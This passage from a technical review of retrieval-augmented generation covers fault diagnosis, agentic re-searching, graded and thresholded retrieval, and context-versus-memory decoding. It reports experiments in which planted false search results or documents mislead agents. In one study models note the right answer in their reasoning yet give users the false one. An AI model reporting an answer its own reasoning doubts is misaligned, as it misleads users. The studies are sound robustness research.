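In the example, only the simpler repair test attributed the wrong answer to the second step. The coverage check and the fuller repair test attributed it to the first step, and the judge attributed it to the third. The next table gives the percentage of altered facts that each method traced to the right step, counting only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

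| Method | Fault at step 1 (91 runs) | Step 2 (51 runs) | Step 3 (35 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage check | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model judge | 43 | 49 | 57 |
| Repair one step, keep later steps | 88 | 59 | not tested |
| Repair one step, redo later steps | 92 | 14 | not tested |

The coverage check's perfect score at the first step is misleading. Early steps rarely contain the final answer even when nothing is wrong, so the check flagged the first step almost every time. The repair tests' high scores at that step may also be inflated, because both tests start with the earliest step and stop as soon as a repair works.

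This order probably explains why redoing the later steps did so badly when the fault was at the second step. The researchers had altered only the agent's copy of the evidence, so when the test restarted the agent from the first step, the agent could fetch the original version. The answer then became correct, and the test wrongly identified the first step as the source of the fault.

Keeping the later steps avoids that problem, but the test can then miss the true cause. If a fault misdirected the later searches, repairing it leaves their misleading results in place, and the answer may stay wrong. The test's lead over the judge at the second step, 59% against 49%, is also too small to be statistically significant with 51 runs.

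Agents often recovered on their own, so no diagnosis was needed. They still answered correctly in about 70% of runs when a fact was altered at the first or second step, but in only 27% when it was altered at the third, with fewer searches left to correct it.

Real systems would be harder to diagnose than these figures suggest, because all four methods received the correct answer. Someone investigating a complaint may be able to supply that answer, but a program that monitors live questions cannot. RAGLog works without the correct answer, but it doesn't support systems in which the model chooses and repeats its own steps.

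## Can the system check and correct its own retrieval?

Many of the errors described so far occurred in systems that search once and answer from whatever comes back. Models are improving quickly, and an agent can search again when a result looks wrong. Tests from 2026 support the view that retrieval errors will soon do little harm where the first search missed the evidence, but support it much less where the search returned something false.

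### Searching again for missing evidence

Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) report strong results for repeated searching in *AgenticRAG*. Their system, built at Microsoft, lets a model search a collection, look for words inside a document, open it at a chosen line and summarize what it has found. On BRIGHT, a set of forum questions whose relevant pages are hard to find, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 49.6% recall at 1, compared with 8.4% for one search on the same engine. That engine trades some quality for speed, and the best embedding model reached 27.8% with a single search. On questions about company filings, GPT-5-mini answered 92% correctly, 2 points below its score when given the right pages directly.

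An agent's advantage over a fixed pipeline can disappear when the pipeline is well designed. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in two systems that used the same search engine. The fixed pipeline searched for several versions of the question at once and gave the model the best 15 passages, while the agent chose its own searches. Across 120 questions, the agent averaged 4.21 out of 5 and the fixed pipeline 4.12, not a significant difference. The agent did better on 41 questions and the fixed pipeline on 44.

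Searching again helped on a question about an edict. The document containing the edict was split into two chunks, and the fixed pipeline kept only the useless one and answered that no such record existed. The agent retrieved the same useless chunk, but then put the missing date back into its query and found the other chunk. On a question about customs revenue, searching again led to a wrong answer. The agent broadened its query from the final total to the total allocated, found a later transfer and combined three amounts into 1,100,000 taels, when the correct answer was 340,000. Every amount came from a real document, so nothing prompted the agent to keep looking.

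A long search is often a sign of trouble. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on the same questions. When only some agents found the key evidence, those agents answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 2.2% for the rest. When agents disagreed, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. New queries may also return documents that earlier ones already found. In one case from *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), twelve rounds of searching returned 60 results but only 28 different documents.

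A search agent can find the right page and still not open it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put the page with the answer at the top of the first results for two open models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Nano. In every condition, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context window, instead of a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer.

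### Searching again after a false result

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models run unlimited web searches, but rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer. One rewritten result named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. On average, the models adopted the false answer 68% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time. They adopted it 33% to 40% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

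The models sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the right answer there, and still gave the user the false one. Telling the models to verify results reduced this. Each question had one fixed false answer, so another search could return it again, as happens when several websites copy the same mistake. Letting the model choose its searches may still help a little, because the models adopted false content more often when it appeared under a context heading, as in ordinary RAG, than when it came from a search tool.

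*DRNoise* (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks. Each task had two sets of records from which an agent could work out the answer, but no single document stated it. One task asked which supplier had both a valid safety certificate and a perfect delivery record for March. The paper then added one ordinary-looking document that named the wrong supplier. Across all the tasks, one such document reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%, although the true evidence was still available and the agents could take up to 100 steps. The false document was much easier to use than the records, so these losses are probably larger than those from a typical bad page.

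A simple model from the same paper shows why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to disprove a false answer, and before each one it stops with probability s. The chance that it stops too soon is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With s = 0.2 and m = 4, this is 59%. Raising the limit from 10 searches to 100 doesn't change this figure, because the agent has usually stopped long before its tenth search.

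True documents can mislead agents too. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that agents sometimes use correct evidence about a similar question to answer the one they were asked. A prompt telling agents to check every condition in the question reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

### Grading passages before the model uses them

Corrective retrieval, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a check between the search and the answer. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describes the method and rebuilt it with free components. A small grading model scores each document from −1 to 1 for its relevance to the question. On PopQA, the scores lead to one of three actions:

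| Scores | Action |
|---|---|
| At least one document above 0.59 | Keep the relevant parts of the documents |
| Every document below −0.99 | Discard them and search the web |
| Anything else | Combine the documents with a web search |

In the reproduction, the method without a second search answered 54.4% of 1,385 questions about obscure subjects correctly, compared with 51.4% for ordinary RAG. With a Wikipedia search added for the uncertain cases, it answered 53.2% correctly. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

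Yalavarthi also measured which words affected the grader's scores in nine cases, and found that the grader mostly matched names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of a biography of Feilden and lowered the score of a text about mitochondria. A correct document about who directed *Titanic* scored low, perhaps because the grader's training included few film titles. Nine cases are very few, but the accuracy figures also show that a high grade can mislead. The grader usually approved the documents for questions about people's religion, yet only 5% of the answers were correct.

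A grader like this would probably approve the shop's 2023 returns policy, because it names the same shop and subject as the current 2026 policy. The system would then skip the new search that might have found the 2026 policy.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, set the threshold for accepting chunks by a statistical method called conformal prediction. They start with questions whose source documents they know and collect the retriever's scores for the correct chunks. They then choose α, the share of correct chunks they are willing to lose. With n correct chunks sorted from the highest score to the lowest, the threshold is the score in position

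⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine correct chunks score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.40, and α is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the system accepts chunks that score at least 0.62. If a new correct chunk comes from the same kind of data, it is equally likely to land in any of the ten gaps above, between and below these nine scores. Eight of those gaps are above 0.62, so it passes with a probability of 80%.

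This does not mean that 80% of the accepted chunks are correct. Suppose searches return 10 correct chunks and 90 wrong ones, and half of the wrong ones score above 0.62. The system would accept about 8 correct chunks and 45 wrong ones. The guarantee also does not cover correct chunks that the search failed to return.

With α at 0.1, filtering increased the share of Llama-3-8B's answers to ExpertQA that an automated judge rated as consistent, from 53.0% to 59.5%. On TAT-QA, a set of financial questions, the share fell from 65.3% to 49.7%. The retriever often missed the correct chunk there, and only 61.4% of the questions had any accepted chunk. Geissler and colleagues recommend checking that figure first, because filtering tends to make answers worse when it is well below 1 − α.

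This method counts a chunk as correct mainly because it comes from the right document, but that document may be out of date. The 2023 policy scored 0.86, so it would pass the threshold in the example. The shop therefore needs a separate check of whether a rule still applies, and ranking by recency alone is a weak substitute.

### Choosing between memory and the document

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) presents Intent-Guided Decoding, which leaves the passages in the context window and adjusts how much the model relies on them as it writes. The prompt specifies whether to answer strictly from the context or to give the true answer and treat the context as possibly misleading, so the system does not infer which the user wants.

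For each token, the method calculates one set of probabilities from the full prompt, one from the most relevant snippet and one from parametric memory. It combines them as

p(token) ∝ p_prompt × (p_context / p_memory)^λ

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A positive λ favors the context and a negative one favors memory. Its value depends on the instruction, how strongly the two sources disagree, and how confident and reliable each appears.

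For example, suppose a false passage places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid:

| | Madrid | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Context | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Memory | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Combined, with λ = −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

Jin and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Instructing the models to give the true answer raised their accuracy by 13 to 65 points on questions with false passages, but lowered it by 0.6 to 7.2 points on questions with correct passages.

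The method can recover an answer only if the model already knows it. The answer from memory must also be stable, so the method averages the probabilities the model gives from memory over three differently worded prompts. With one prompt, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with false passages fell from 73.7% to 54.5%. None of the test sets contained documents newer than the model's memory. If a correct document reported a recent change, the instruction to distrust the context could make the model return to its outdated answer.

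The method would not help the shop, because the model has no memory of the shop's policy. The method also makes models follow false passages at least as closely as before when they are instructed to answer strictly from the context. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, so builders can't use it with every commercial model.

### Putting the whole collection in the window

If the collection is small enough, the builder can skip the search and give the model everything. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* with the manuals for three factory machines, about 248,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 mini and nano answered 73.1% of the safety questions correctly with all the manuals and 65.4% with passages from an embedding search. The full manuals cost 11.8 cents per question, 26 times as much as the search, but the delay did not differ significantly.

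Putting the full manuals in the context window removes the risk that the search misses the answer, but the model still has to find it in the text. In 27 cases, the model answered correctly with embedding search but not with the full manuals; the reverse happened in 52. The model was right to abstain in some of the cases marked wrong, because the expected answer relied on information missing from the manuals' text.

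Larger collections are harder to search. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to pick the right document from its context. At about 45,000 tokens, it was right 95.8% of the time, as good as an ordinary embedding retriever. Near a million tokens, it was right 0.2% of the time because irrelevant documents had taken nearly all the attention. Changes to the attention mechanism raised this to 20.0%, about level with the embedding retriever's 20.2%. Much larger models may do better, but these results show that a context window can hold a collection that the model can't search well.

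For the shop, loading everything would have the same drawback as retrieving a second chunk, since both policies would be in the window.

### Cost and shared errors

Agentic search uses more tokens because each result stays in the context window for the following steps. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, it used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on the company filings. Users are also likely to wait longer, since each search depends on the previous result. The extra searching may improve results only slightly. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), an agent that explored files scored 77.4, compared with 74.7 for a keyword search, but used 39 times as many tokens. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work by McCleary and Ghawaly in which accuracy stopped rising after about three searches.

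A second model can check the answer, but it may make the same mistake. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a checker misses 20% of errors. If it misses them at random, 2 wrong answers reach users. If 5 of the 10 come from outdated documents that the checker also relies on, it passes all 5 and 1 of the other 5, so 6 reach users. A different checker might not help if it received the same documents.

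A model that checks its own work may also be influenced by its first answer. Pagadala and colleagues gave four open models passages that contained the correct answer, and sometimes showed them their own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently. Seeing the wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points and the other three models' by no more than 2. Builders can avoid this by leaving the earlier answer out of the context window when the model tries again.

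Checks seem more useful when they bring in new evidence. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose between the agent's answer and the fixed pipeline's, using the passages that both had cited. It picked the better answer in 50 of the 67 cases where it made a choice and one answer was better, and the average score rose to 4.36. This method requires running both systems and making two comparisons for each question. Xia and colleagues ran several separate searches for the same question and discarded those in which the model gave up or expressed uncertainty. This raised accuracy by 2.6% to 4.9% compared with choosing an answer by the same methods without the filter.

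A program could catch the error by looking up the policy's replacement in the shop's records, if someone had recorded it there.
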